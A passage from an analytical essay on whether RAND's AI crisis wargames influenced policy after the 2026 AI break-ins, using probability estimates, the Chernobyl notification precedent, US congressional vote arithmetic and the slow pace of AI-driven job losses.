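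An exercise may have influenced a policy without anyone recording it. Some of RAND's players were serving officials, and when the Hugging Face attack became public, one of them might have remembered a game. Outsiders can still look for signs of influence in a policy's details. After a summer of AI break-ins, almost any government would have asked for incident reports. If the chance of such a request was 95% with the exercises and 90% without them, the request is almost no evidence that the exercises influenced it.

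A more unusual measure would be better evidence of influence. European officials wanted governments to write information-sharing terms into their contracts with AI companies. Suppose a government had a 30% chance of doing this if it had played FlowGPT and a 3% chance if it had not. Someone who initially thought influence was as likely as not should put it at about 91% after seeing such a contract. The same test applies to the Force's report in February. A list of which systems to disconnect first, or a secure telephone line that works when ordinary networks fail, would be much stronger evidence of influence from RAND's games than another call for information sharing.

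### Waiting for the crisis

The incidents of 2026 achieved in a few months what dozens of games had not. This fits an argument by Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, that a crisis may open the way to agreements. One precedent is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which countries adopted in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had at first kept quiet about the explosion's effects.

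The American government's response to the incidents has so far been largely voluntary, and the November 2026 elections may not change that quickly. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To overcome a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and kill switches could attract majorities that large, and thinks support will grow as concern about AI does. A serious attack could speed up that growth.

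Relying on a crisis is still a bad plan, because nobody can choose its size. The visa forms did no damage, but an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency would kill people before anyone was persuaded. A crisis can also divide governments. RAND's players treated China as a partner or an enemy depending on whom they suspected. An agreement on how to share evidence would be most useful in the first days of a crisis, before anyone knew who was responsible.

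Waiting is even less likely to work for job losses, because unemployment may never rise suddenly enough to force leaders to meet. If it rose by a tenth of a percentage point a month, it would take more than four years to go from 5% to 10%, and no single month's figures would look like an emergency.
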